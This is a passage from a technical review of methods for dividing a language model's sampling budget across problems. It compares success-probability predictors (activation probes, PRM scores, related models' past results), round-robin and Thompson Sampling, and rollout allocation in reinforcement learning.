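The survey doesn't show that the allocations in the 13 papers were poor for the problems tested. Bae could work out the budget times mean p for eight of the papers. In five of the eight, the easier settings had a product between about 4 and 17, a range in which giving harder problems more attempts is close to optimal. In Park and colleagues' experiments on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the product was between 9 and 15. On the AIME problems, it ranged from 8.7 down to 0.3 for the smallest model. Many other settings in the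 surveyed papers fall between 1.5 and 4, where Bae has no evidence either way.

A workload can have low accuracy without being hard in this sense. Among the surveyed papers with usable figures, the median accuracy of a single attempt was about 36%, and 16 attempts at that rate produce nearly six correct ones on average. The same rule would do poorly with two attempts per problem or with a much weaker model.

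Some of the disagreement is only in the wording. Nguyen's paper opens with the complaint that uniform allocation leaves hard questions "under-explored", but its formula favours problems of intermediate difficulty and may give the hardest ones no attempts beyond an initial round. Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning do something similar for a different reason. According to Bae, several of their methods drop problems that the model always or never solves, because a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail provides no training signal.

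Coverage counts every solved problem equally, but a user may care most about the one that nobody has solved. The marginal-value rule can account for this by multiplying p(1 − p)^k by the value of a solution. In the example with 30 attempts, the hardest problem gets its first attempt once solving it is worth about 1.8 times as much as solving each of the others. If solving it is worth ten times as much, it gets 18 of the 30 attempts, though those 18 give it less than a 9% chance of being solved.

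## Predicting success before the first attempt

Both allocation rules need a value of p for every problem before sampling begins. An allocator can predict p from information that already exists or takes little compute to obtain. Measuring p by sampling would use too many attempts, since distinguishing a success probability of 1% from one of 0.1% takes hundreds, more than most problems will ever get.

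Researchers judge these predictions mainly by two measures. The Spearman rank correlation compares the ranking of problems by predicted success rate with their ranking by measured success rate. It is 1 when the rankings match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated. AUROC applies when each outcome is a pass or a fail. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one, so guessing gives 0.5. Both measures depend only on how the predictions rank the problems, not on the size of the predicted probabilities. Halving every prediction therefore leaves both unchanged, but it roughly doubles the attempts that the target-probability rule assigns to hard problems.

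### A predictor trained on measured success rates

The learned approach starts with Damani and colleagues. For mathematics, they had the model Mathstral-7B attempt each problem in a large collection 128 times and recorded the share of correct answers, s. With 15,000 training problems, that comes to about 1.9 million attempts, but these are made only once. The predictor trained on these shares needs no attempts on a new problem.

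The predictor has two forms. One is a small two-layer neural network that takes as input the language model's last hidden state, the list of numbers the model has computed by the time it finishes reading the question. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the prediction adds almost no computation. The other form, used for mathematics, fine-tunes the language model itself with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. It takes slightly more computation to run, but still very little compared with writing out a solution.

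Both forms learn by minimising the cross-entropy between the measured rate s and the prediction q:

loss = −[s·log q + (1 − s)·log(1 − q)].

For any given s, the loss is smallest at q = s, so training pushes the prediction towards the success rate itself, not just the right ordering of problems. If s = 0.1, the loss is 0.33 at q = 0.1, 0.44 at q = 0.3 and 0.47 at q = 0.01. Near zero, however, small errors add very little to the loss. For example, predicting 1% for a problem that the model never solves adds only 0.01. The labels are also imprecise there, because the model has a 28% chance of getting no correct answers in 128 attempts at a problem with p = 0.01.

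On the mathematics test problems, the predictor's average loss was 0.48. Predicting the average success rate for every problem would have given 0.69, and a perfect predictor 0.34, so the predictor closed 60% of the gap. It placed problems on the correct side of the median difficulty 84% of the time. On programming problems it closed a similar share of the gap, but small errors on success probabilities near zero led to some poor allocations of attempts.

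Label quality also depends on the grader. The first automatic grader that Damani and colleagues used rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 25/2 where the key had 12.5. This made some easy problems look hard, so they had to add a language model as a second check.

The allocator uses the predictions in two ways. When all the questions are available at once, it predicts p for each and applies the marginal-value rule to the whole batch. A service that answers questions as they arrive can't do this, but it can use a coarser method that assigns attempts by group. The allocator sets the number of attempts for each group in advance, using held-out questions, and each new question gets its group's number. The average number of attempts stays within budget only if new questions resemble the held-out ones.

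On mathematics, the two methods performed almost identically. At average budgets of eight or more attempts per problem, they matched the success rate of uniform allocation with 25–50% less computation, but the gains were marginal at smaller budgets. Correct attempts were identified with an answer key, so these savings apply to coverage.

The savings were smaller for chat, where a reward model scores replies because they have no right or wrong answer. Here the predictor estimated how much each further attempt would raise the best score. On the full test set of real conversations, this reduced computation by 0–10% at equal reward. Even perfect predictions would have saved only 15–25%. The researchers also tested a subset containing the 10% of queries whose replies varied least in score and the 10% whose replies varied most. Savings there reached 25–40%, but reallocation is easiest on these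 queries, so a chat service's savings should be closer to the 0–10% found on the full test set.

### Reading the activations with a linear probe

Much of the later work uses an even simpler predictor, the linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in one activation vector. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary school students. One probe predicts how hard a problem is for students, as scored from their results, and another predicts how often the model solves it.

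For two Qwen2.5-Math models, the second probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with measured success rates. For GPT-OSS-20B, a model with adjustable reasoning effort, the correlation fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. This drop matters because current models usually reason at length before answering. A regression on word frequencies did worse in every case, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.47.

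Part of the decline may come from the labels. The researchers made only five attempts per problem with GPT-OSS, so a measured success rate could take just six values. A stronger model also solves more problems on all five attempts, which leaves fewer differences to predict. But AUROC also fell when they predicted whether a majority vote over five answers would be right, from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A small nonlinear network recovered most of that loss, reaching 0.76, but was much worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates.

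Even a moderate correlation can be useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which of several models should answer each question, and reported matching the best single model on the MATH benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on the label it is trained to predict. The probes for student difficulty reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, far above those for the model's own success. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap, with correlations of up to 0.88 for human ratings of AMC problems and 0.58 for grade-school problems whose ratings came from language models' attempts. A probe that predicts human difficulty well may therefore predict p only moderately well.

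The figures for programming tasks are higher but harder to interpret. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 tasks. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether the first program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. When Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.84. The model made one attempt per task, and about 40% passed. The results therefore show that the probe can separate likely passes from likely failures, but not whether it can separate a success probability of 0.1 from one of 0.01, which an allocator also needs to do.

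Prompt length is also a weak baseline. On the same benchmark, LiveCodeBench, Lugoloobi and colleagues obtained an AUROC of about 0.90 from probes on two small coding models, but word frequencies alone gave about 0.85. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that features of the question predicted correctness across questions about as well as hidden states did, even though those hidden states included the start of the answer. The hidden states did help distinguish between two answers to the same question, but this doesn't help divide a budget among questions before sampling. Anyone building a probe should therefore compare it with a good text-based predictor before attributing its accuracy to the activations.

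A probe also needs access to the activations, which a company may not provide for a closed model. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) acknowledges this limitation of its method, which estimates difficulty from hidden states without generating any output.

### Predictions from the text of the question

An allocator without access to the model's activations can still use the question itself. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 16 features. Most are simple properties of the text, such as its length, the number of sentences, and whether it contains a fraction or words that suggest several steps. One is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, which takes a single model call.

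The policy predicts the number of attempts directly instead of estimating p. The system chooses its answer by majority vote, so the formula for the probability of at least one success doesn't apply. The researchers collected 48 responses to each of 200 questions and used them to estimate the vote's accuracy with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts. For each question, they found the number of attempts that maximised accuracy minus a fixed penalty per attempt, and trained a set of small decision trees to predict that number. Changing the budget changes the penalty, so the policy has to be retrained, but the same responses can be reused.

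With a budget of three attempts per question, DeepSeek-V3 reached 57.5% on MATH, compared with 51.7% under uniform allocation. However, the uniform baseline made only two attempts per question, because three was not among the options, and a vote between two answers is no better than a single answer. Assigning the number of attempts at random, with an average of three per question, gave 53.4%.

The policy's reported accuracy is probably also too high. Zhai and colleagues say that it chose the ideal number of attempts for 91–99% of questions. Holding out a fifth of 200 questions leaves only 40 for testing, so the average accuracy should vary by several points between splits by chance. The reported variation is 0.2 points or less, which suggests that the figures include training questions. In a separate test on pooled data, the policy agreed with the ideal number 82% of the time, compared with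 75% for always choosing one attempt. This result may also be too high, because each question appeared nine times, once for each combination of three models and three budgets, and a random split could put the same question in both the training and the test data.

It is also unclear whether the policy predicts success without first attempting the problem. The feature-importance analysis includes "single_pass_acc", which is described as a direct signal of difficulty but is missing from the list of 16 features. If it is the measured accuracy of single attempts, the policy depends on the information its predictions are supposed to replace.

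A PRM can also estimate the chance of success from the text alone by scoring the bare question. Park and colleagues adjust this score and use it as p. Scoring takes one pass through the PRM and needs no new training if a suitable PRM exists. But the raw score depends only on the question, so it is the same for a weak model and a strong one and cannot be the right probability for both. Asking a model for its own chance of success is just as simple, but models judge difficulty poorly when asked directly and tend to be overconfident.

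### How closely each signal tracks success

Bae compared several signals with success rates measured from large sets of recorded attempts, but did not include a PRM's score for the question alone. The table lists those results alongside the results for probes. The two studies used different models and problems, so the figures can be compared only within each study.

| Signal | Models making the attempts | Rank correlation with p | Study |
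|---|---|---|---|
| Question length | Qwen2.5-Math, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.19–0.30 | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| Word frequencies | Qwen2.5-Math, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.25–0.47 | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| Linear probe on activations | Qwen2.5-Math, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.40–0.64 | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| Word frequencies | Models with mean p below 0.1 | 0.05–0.23 | Bae |
| Text embeddings and a small model's ratings | Models with mean p below 0.1 | 0.10–0.46 | Bae |
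| Strong models' ratings | Pythia | 0.36–0.40 | Bae |
| Strong models' ratings | Llama-3-70B | 0.77–0.81 | Bae |
| A dissimilar model's past results | Llama-3-8B | 0.42 | Bae |
| A related model's past results | Models with mean p below 0.1 | 0.69–0.93 | Bae |

Bae had Gemini and Claude rate the difficulty of 128 MATH problems without seeing any model's results. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.89). They also correlated well with the success rates of Llama-3-70B, a little less with those of Llama-3-8B (0.69–0.71), less again with those of Gemma-2B (0.58–0.60), and poorly with those of the Pythia models. The raters and problems were the same throughout, so the decline must come from the models attempting the problems.

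A strong model fails on problems that need a long argument or an unfamiliar idea, which a reader can recognize from the text. Pythia-1.4B fails about 99% of its attempts on MATH, so it must also fail on many problems that look easy. Which problems it sometimes solves may depend on whether its training data included something similar, or on whether the answer is a number it often guesses, and a reader can't see either from the question. Bae showed the rater twenty problems that Pythia-1.4B had solved or failed, but this raised the correlation only from 0.37 to 0.40.

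Ties at zero don't fully explain the low correlation. Pythia-1.4B failed every recorded attempt on 64% of the 128 problems, and ratings that put all the problems in a strict order can't reproduce those ties. But a strict order that was otherwise perfect would still reach a correlation of about 0.86.

### A related model's past results

A related model's record predicts p much better because models of similar ability are likely to succeed and fail on the same problems for the same hidden reasons. For a Pythia model, Bae used the record of another Pythia model, but the two models need not come from the same family. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, which Bae cites, found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH.

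A model's success rates can be easier to predict from the record of a similar model than from that of a stronger one. In a test with newly generated attempts, Bae predicted the success rates of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters from the records of two larger ones. The correlation was 0.62 using the 1.5-billion-parameter model's record and 0.56 using the 7-billion-parameter model's. Predicting a stronger model from weaker ones can also fail, and the Pythia models' results were a poor guide to Llama-3-8B's. If a weak model fails almost every problem, there is no way to tell from its record which of those problems a stronger model would solve easily.

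The correlation can also be low between models of the same family. On graduate-level science questions that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time, its success rates correlated at only 0.22 with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Restricting the comparison to hard questions removes the contrast between problems the model nearly always solves and those it rarely solves. Someone allocating attempts among hard problems should therefore measure the correlation on hard problems alone.

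A related model's success rate must be converted into an estimate of p for the target model, the one that will make the attempts. Bae does this using a calibration set of problems for which both models' results are known. Bae sorts these problems into five equal groups by the related model's success rate, then assigns each new problem the range of success rates that the target model achieved in its group. The same conversion works for a difficulty rating or any other score.

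Past results require no extra computation when the runs would have happened anyway. Developers run the same benchmarks on every new version of a model, and reinforcement learning reuses the same training problems many times. The results for each problem still have to be stored and matched to the next run. Making new attempts with a smaller model just to obtain a record is less attractive. Bae tried this with 16 attempts per problem, and the added computation outweighed the benefit, partly because the smaller model also failed nearly every hard problem. A problem that no model has attempted has no record, so the allocator has to rely on weaker signals or the results of its own first attempts.

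## Updating the estimate as attempts fail or succeed

The result of each attempt is evidence about p, the problem's success probability. If p were 0.3, twenty failures in a row would happen less than once in a thousand times, so an allocator that started with that estimate should lower it after such a run. If a verifier checks each attempt, the allocator can also stop working on a problem once it is solved, and use the predictions to decide which unsolved problems to keep trying.

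### The beta prior and its update

A single predicted number gives no indication of how far a few failures should move it. A beta distribution does. Written Beta(a, b), it describes the plausible values of p for one problem and has the mean a/(a + b). After s successes and f failures it becomes Beta(a + s, b + f), so a and b work like counts of earlier successes and failures. If the first k attempts all fail, the mean falls to

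a/(a + b + k).

The priors Beta(1, 9), Beta(10, 90) and Beta(0.1, 0.9) all start with an estimate of 0.10. After 20 failures, the estimate falls to 0.033 (1/30) under Beta(1, 9), 0.083 under Beta(10, 90) and 0.005 under Beta(0.1, 0.9). The larger a + b is in a Beta(a, b) prior, the more failures it takes to move the estimate.

The prior also changes the chance of success over several attempts. When a = 1 and k attempts have failed, the chance that the next m attempts all fail is (b + k)/(b + k + m). If p is known to be 0.10, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Under Beta(1, 9), the same 29 attempts give only a 29/38, or 76%, chance, because about 9% of the distribution lies below p = 0.01. Reaching 95% takes 171 attempts. After 20 failures, another 29 attempts have a 50% chance of producing a success.

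### Stopping at the first success

When a verifier checks each attempt before the next one starts, the expected number of attempts under a cap of N is (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, as before. This is the sum of (1 − p)^j for j from 0 to N − 1, because attempt j + 1 takes place only if the first j all failed. The predicted p affects the expected number only by setting the cap. Suppose a problem has p = 0.5 but the prediction is 0.1. For a 95% target, the allocator plans 29 attempts when five would be enough. Launching all 29 at once wastes 24, but checking them one at a time takes only two on average, so an estimate that is too low adds almost no attempts. If the prediction is 0.5 and p is actually 0.1, the cap is five and the chance of success is only 41%, but the allocator can raise the cap after five failures.

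When attempts run one after another, the allocator uses the prediction only to decide which problems to try first and when to give up on one. The prediction matters more when somebody is waiting for the answer to a single problem, because the attempts then have to run in parallel and the allocator must decide in advance how many to run.

With a large set of problems, the hardware can stay busy even though each problem gets its attempts one at a time. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, describe a scheduler that does this in rounds. In each round it sends the model one batch of attempts at many different problems, and it updates its estimates before the next round. The researchers concede that when attempts are very long and batches are small, the time lost between rounds could equal the time the method saves.

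### Why round-robin is hard to beat

Suppose an allocator has no information that distinguishes one problem from another, so every problem starts with the same prior, say Beta(1, 9). The first attempt at any problem then has a 10% chance of success, which falls to 9.1% after one failure and 8.3% after two. The best problem to try next is always the unsolved one with the fewest failures, which produces round-robin, one attempt at each unsolved problem in turn.

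Bae derives this from classical results on sequential search. An attempt either solves a problem or makes it look less promising, so there is never a reason to make an attempt just to learn whether a problem deserves more. Each attempt can go to the problem with the highest current chance of success. The argument assumes that attempts are independent and use equal resources, and that the verifier uses no resources and is effectively never wrong.

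Round-robin already improves on uniform allocation because it gives the attempts saved on solved problems to unsolved ones. When a verifier is available, round-robin is therefore a better baseline for a new allocator, which may beat uniform allocation only because it stops at the first success.

Round-robin is weak on hard workloads, where problems the model can't solve stay in the cycle until the budget runs out. With Pythia-1.4B on MATH, it spends at least 64% of the budget on problems the model never solved. Preventing this requires information about the individual problems.

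### Thompson Sampling with a history prior

Thompson Sampling, a policy from 1933, is one way to use the results of earlier attempts. Before each attempt, the allocator draws one random value of p from the current distribution for each unsolved problem, then attempts the problem with the highest draw. A failure shifts that problem's distribution downwards, which makes later high draws less likely. A problem with a low but uncertain estimate still gets an occasional attempt.

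Bae combined it with a history prior, a forecast from a related model's past results on the same problems. After the five-group conversion described earlier, each problem's prior is a list of the target model's success rates on other problems in its group. Each failure multiplies the weight of every value p on the list by 1 − p, so high values quickly lose weight while values near zero keep almost all of theirs.

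The next table gives results from replaying recorded attempts with a perfect verifier. The last three columns show Thompson Sampling's gain over round-robin, in percentage points of problems solved, at average budgets of 4, 16 and 64 attempts per problem.

| Workload | Round-robin solved, 16 attempts | Change at 4 | Change at 16 | Change at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 14.1% | +7.9 | +12.5 | +12.3 |
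| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | 18.6% | +8.7 | +13.8 | +12.3 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | +2.5 | +4.0 | +3.8 |
| Lean proofs, Llama-3-8B | 40.0% | +4.1 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 48.2% | +6.3 | +2.7 | +2.1 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 78.2% | +6.4 | +1.1 | −0.6 |

On MATH with Pythia-1.4B, the share of problems solved rose from 14% to about 27% at 16 attempts per problem. The gain came from the history, because Thompson Sampling stayed within half a point of round-robin on every workload and budget when every problem had the same prior. Two other policies, one using an optimistic upper estimate of p and the other using its mean, gained about as much from the history-based prior on the hardest workloads. Bae also tested a version of giving harder problems more attempts, which samples each problem until it succeeds or reaches a cap that rises with difficulty. It never beat round-robin and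 trailed it by 4.4 points on the Lean proofs at 16 attempts per problem.

These replays count every attempt as using the same amount of compute. When Bae counted output length instead, the gain on the four hardest workloads held or grew, because correct attempts were shorter than incorrect ones. Bae did not measure how long any policy would take to run.

### How good the history has to be

To find out how much information is enough, Bae added increasing amounts of noise to the related model's record and rebuilt the prior each time. On MATH with Pythia-1.4B at 16 attempts per problem, the gain shrank steadily as the prior's rank correlation with the true success rates fell.

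| Rank correlation of the prior | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from round-robin (points) | +12.2 | +8.5 | +4.2 | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −1.1 |

Thompson Sampling broke even at a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 on the three workloads in this test. The policy based on the mean needed a correlation of about 0.55 to break even on one of them. Difficulty ratings by Gemini and Claude correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 with the Pythia models' success rates. Using these ratings changed the share of problems solved by between −0.1 and +1.7 percentage points, about as expected from the noise test. A regression on word frequencies gave no gain.

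In principle, weak information should neither help nor hurt, because a correct prior would assign similar distributions to all the problems. The small calibration set is one likely cause of the losses. It contains half of the 128 problems, split into five groups of about 13, so each group's list of success rates partly reflects chance. A larger set of past problems might lower the break-even point.

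A high correlation doesn't guarantee a gain either. In a test on newly generated attempts at 200 hard MATH problems, Bae used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's record to allocate attempts for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The correlation was 0.77, well above break-even, but Thompson Sampling scored 1.6 points below round-robin at four attempts per problem and 4.2 points below at 16. The policy with the optimistic estimate scored 10.9 points below at 16. Round-robin solved 86% of the problems at four attempts and 91% at 16, so any gain had to come from the few that remained, and an imperfect prior steers attempts away from those.

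Bae addresses this by mixing the history prior with the distribution for all problems. The history gets weight w and the overall distribution gets 1 − w, so setting w = 0 brings back round-robin. Suppose a problem's group contains only problems that the target model never solved. The history alone puts p at zero, and the problem may never get the attempt that would correct this estimate. With w = 0.75 and an overall average success rate of 62%, the estimate starts at about 0.16 instead, so the problem can still get attempts.

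Choosing w by cross-validation on problems with known results eliminated the loss at 16 attempts and reduced the loss at four from 1.7 points to 0.5. But on a harder workload, it also reduced the gain of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 2.9 points to 1.6 at four attempts per problem. A fixed weight of 0.75 did better on both workloads, but Bae chose it after seeing the results and recommends cross-validation.

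The large gains come from offline replays of weak, older models. In the test with newer models, the gain was only two or three points at a small budget, and there was none at 16 attempts. This fits the pattern in the first table, since round-robin was already solving 58% of the problems by then. With a strong current model, the gain would probably be large only on problems that the model usually fails.

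### When no verifier can confirm a success

Without a verifier, a system can't observe successes or failures, so it can't update a beta distribution for p in this way, but it can observe whether its answers agree. Nguyen's two-phase method first makes K pilot attempts at every question and estimates p from their disagreement. It then divides the rest of the budget using the marginal-value rule. The final answer is the majority vote over all the attempts, including the pilots.

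Disagreement is measured by vote entropy. If q(a) is the share of the K pilots that gave answer a, then

H = −(1/log K) · Σ q(a) log q(a),

which is 0 when all the answers match and 1 when they all differ. The estimate is p = e^(−H/τ), where τ is a setting with a default of 1. This is an assumed formula, not a relationship fitted to measured success rates.

With the default of two pilots, the answers either match or differ, so H is 0 or 1 and p is 1 or e^(−1), about 0.37. If the answers match, the estimated value of another attempt, p(1 − p)^k, is zero and the question gets no more attempts. Questions with differing answers all have the same estimate, so the greedy rule splits the remaining attempts evenly among them. Changing τ changes that estimate but not the split. For 100 questions and a budget of 400 attempts, the pilots use 200. If the answers differ on 40 questions, each of those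 gets five more attempts.

More pilots allow finer distinctions, but the default formula still cannot cut off attempts on a hopeless question. Its estimate never falls below 0.37, while the value of another attempt, after two or more attempts, peaks at p = 1/3 or less. Among questions whose pilot answers disagree, those with lower estimates therefore get more attempts. With three pilots, a question with three different answers gets two more attempts before one with a two-to-one split gets any.

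Two pilots can also agree on a wrong answer. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, as in the earlier majority-vote example, both pilots give that answer 36% of the time, and the method then stops.

Nguyen nevertheless reports an average accuracy gain of 2.3 points over uniform allocation across five models and five benchmarks, mostly at budgets of four to eight attempts per question. The table shows average accuracy for three of the models at four attempts. Adaptive-Consistency is an older method that keeps sampling answers to each question until one has a clear enough lead.

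| Model | Uniform | Model rates difficulty itself | Adaptive-Consistency | Two-phase method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.5% | 42.0% | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 60.3% | 61.8% | 62.9% |

The two smaller models gained most on grade-school word problems, 5.5 points each, compared with 1.8 and 1.2 on MATH500. Adaptive-Consistency did slightly better than the two-phase method on the word problems for all three models. But its total number of attempts depends on how many questions stop early, whereas the two-phase method uses exactly the number planned.

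A beta distribution can also describe the vote. In *Dual-Dimensional Consistency* (2026), the unknown quantity is the share of attempts that would give the currently leading answer. The distribution starts at Beta(1, 1), and each new attempt adds to a if it supports the leader and to b if it doesn't. Sampling stops once there is a more than 95% chance that the leader's true share exceeds one half. If every attempt counted as 1, four matching answers in a row would be enough. The method instead weights each attempt by a confidence score computed from the model's token probabilities. Because nothing keeps those weights close to 1, the 95% is better treated as a tunable threshold than a real probability. It also applies only to the vote, not to whether the answer is correct, so a model that consistently makes the same mistake reaches the threshold quickly.

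### Reinforcement learning on recurring problems

The same estimates have a different use in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Here a model repeatedly attempts the same training problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The aim isn't coverage but a group of attempts with both successes and failures, since only a mixed group provides a training signal. The chance that n attempts include both outcomes is

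1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 8 independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting at least one success and at least one failure is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% at p = 0.01 or 0.99.

*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIP, a method that predicts p before sampling. VIP represents the text of each problem as a list of numbers and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have similar outputs. After each training step, the observed success rates replace the old estimates for the problems just attempted and shift the estimates for problems with similar wording. These updates are important because p changes during training.

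VIP then sets the number of attempts to minimise the random variation in the training update. For RLOO, one of the two training methods tested, a problem adds variation proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1), and the best n − 1 is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), within fixed limits. If a problem with p = 0.5 gets 11 attempts, one with p = 0.1 gets seven and one with p = 0.01 gets three.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with an average of eight attempts per problem, adding VIP to RLOO raised the trained model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 3.4% to 9.7%. But the share of 2025 AIME problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 45% to 34% with VIP, although the paper describes its gains as consistent. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so both the gain and the drop are noisy. Replacing the Gaussian process with a simpler regression lowered average accuracy on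 the 2024 problems by 2.7 points, about as much as replacing the allocation rule with one based on inverse accuracy. VIP's calculations added about 1% to training time.

SARA, the method of Nomand and colleagues, updates its estimate for each problem while that problem's group of k attempts is still in progress. Each problem's success probability starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, and each problem gets two attempts. Once a group is mixed, meaning it has both a success and a failure, SARA completes the group and keeps it. If all n attempts so far have had the same outcome, the chance that the full group will be mixed is (k − n)/(k + 1), and SARA drops the problem when this falls below 0.45. For k = 8, the chance is 5/9 after three identical outcomes and 4/9 after four, so SARA drops the problem after the fourth and starts a new one.

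Nomand and colleagues report a loss of only 8.6%, well below the 4/9 chance of discarding a useful group under Beta(1, 1). This suggests that Beta(1, 1) describes these problems poorly. It treats all values of p as equally likely, but most training problems had p close to 0 or 1, and uniform sampling produced a mixed group only about 26% of the time. Using a prior fitted to past results would probably make it possible to drop hopeless problems sooner.

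The paper's headline saving of 22% is relative to dynamic sampling, which generates full groups and discards those that don't contain both successes and failures. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPS is an earlier method that uses past results to predict which problems the model will solve in some attempts but not all.

| Method | Average accuracy | Attempts (millions) |
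|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 46.5% | 0.15 |
| DPS | 53.1% | 0.15 |
| SARA | 53.3% | 0.49 |
| Dynamic sampling | 54.0% | 0.63 |
| SARA with DPS | 54.9% | 0.21 |

SARA alone used more than three times as many attempts as DPS for almost the same accuracy. Combining them worked best: DPS chose which problems to try, and SARA checked the forecasts against the first few results. The differences among the top methods are small, and the preprint's code was not yet public. Still, the combination works the same way as Bae's replays, where past results provided the starting estimate and new failures corrected it.

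## How overestimated success probabilities leave hard problems short of attempts

An allocator can use new results to correct a bad estimate only until it sets the number of attempts. If it sets that number in advance, as the target-probability rule does, an error in the predicted success probability leads to the wrong number of attempts.

If a problem has a true success probability of 0.02 but a predicted one of 0.3, the rule gives it far too few attempts. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the predicted probability gives ln(0.05)/ln(0.7) ≈ 8.4, which rounds up to nine attempts, while the true probability gives 149. With nine attempts, the chance of at least one success is 17%.

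If q is the predicted probability, the chance of success under the rule, ignoring rounding, is

1 − (1 − C)^(ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q)).

For small probabilities, the exponent is close to p/q. If the prediction q is twice the true p, a 95% chance of at least one success falls to about 78%. It falls to 45% if q is five times p, and to 26% if q is ten times p.

### Why hard problems lose most

The required number of attempts grows roughly as 1/p, so overestimating p by the same absolute amount causes a far larger shortfall when p is small. In the table, every prediction is 0.1 too high and the target is 95%.

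| True p | Attempts needed | Predicted p | Attempts assigned | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.2 | 14 | 77% |
| 0.02 | 149 | 0.12 | 24 | 38% |
| 0.005 | 598 | 0.105 | 28 | 13% |

Errors on hard problems are also more likely to be overestimates. A prediction can't fall below zero, so when p is 0.005 there is much more room for error above it than below. A predictor trained to minimise its average error also gives each problem roughly the mean success rate of problems that look similar. Park and colleagues point out that this gives too few attempts to every problem whose true p is below that mean.

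Underestimating p only wastes attempts under this rule. If the true p is 0.3 and the prediction is 0.02, the problem gets 149 attempts when nine would be enough. A cap of 64 reduces the waste from 140 attempts to 55, and stopping at the first success nearly eliminates it. Neither measure adds attempts when p is overestimated.

### Using raw PRM scores as probabilities

Park and colleagues measured these errors for PRMs. They took partial solutions by six language models, had the model that wrote each one finish it eight times, and compared the share of correct completions with the PRM's score. Their main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had done best among small open PRMs on a PRM benchmark.

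Most of the errors were overestimates. Some histograms have a separate peak near +1, where the PRM gave almost full marks to partial solutions that the model almost never completed correctly. Overestimates account for 71–92% of the total squared error on MATH500, depending on the model, and at least 96% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worst for weak models and for hard, unfamiliar problems. Their figures support the second claim better than the first. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates across groups of similar predictions, was larger on AIME than on MATH500 for five of the six models. On MATH500, it was 0.28 for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, and 0.10 for the strongest, Qwen-2.5-7B. But on AIME, it was 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.51 for R1-Qwen-7B, the most accurate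 of the six on those problems. One possible reason is that a weak model makes obvious mistakes early, which lower the PRM's score, while a stronger one can write plausible steps that still lead to a wrong answer.

Park and colleagues then used the PRM's raw score for each problem to set the number of attempts, with a 99% target and a cap of 64. On MATH500 they averaged 1.04 attempts per problem, or 1.6% of the full budget, so accuracy was almost the same as with a single attempt.

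| Model | One attempt | Adaptive, raw PRM scores | All 64 attempts | Points lost by adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 22.8% | 47.6% | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 46.7% | 64.4% | 17.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 67.3% | 82.4% | 15.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 75.7% | 86.4% | 10.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 69.7% | 76.6% | 6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 5.5 |

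With a 99% target, a problem gets a single attempt only if its predicted p is at least 0.99. The average was 1.04 attempts, so the PRM must have scored at least 480 of the 500 questions that high. On AIME the average was 1.25, so the PRM gave at least 45 of the 60 questions a score of 0.99 or more. The six models' average success rates on those questions ranged from 0.4% to 14%.

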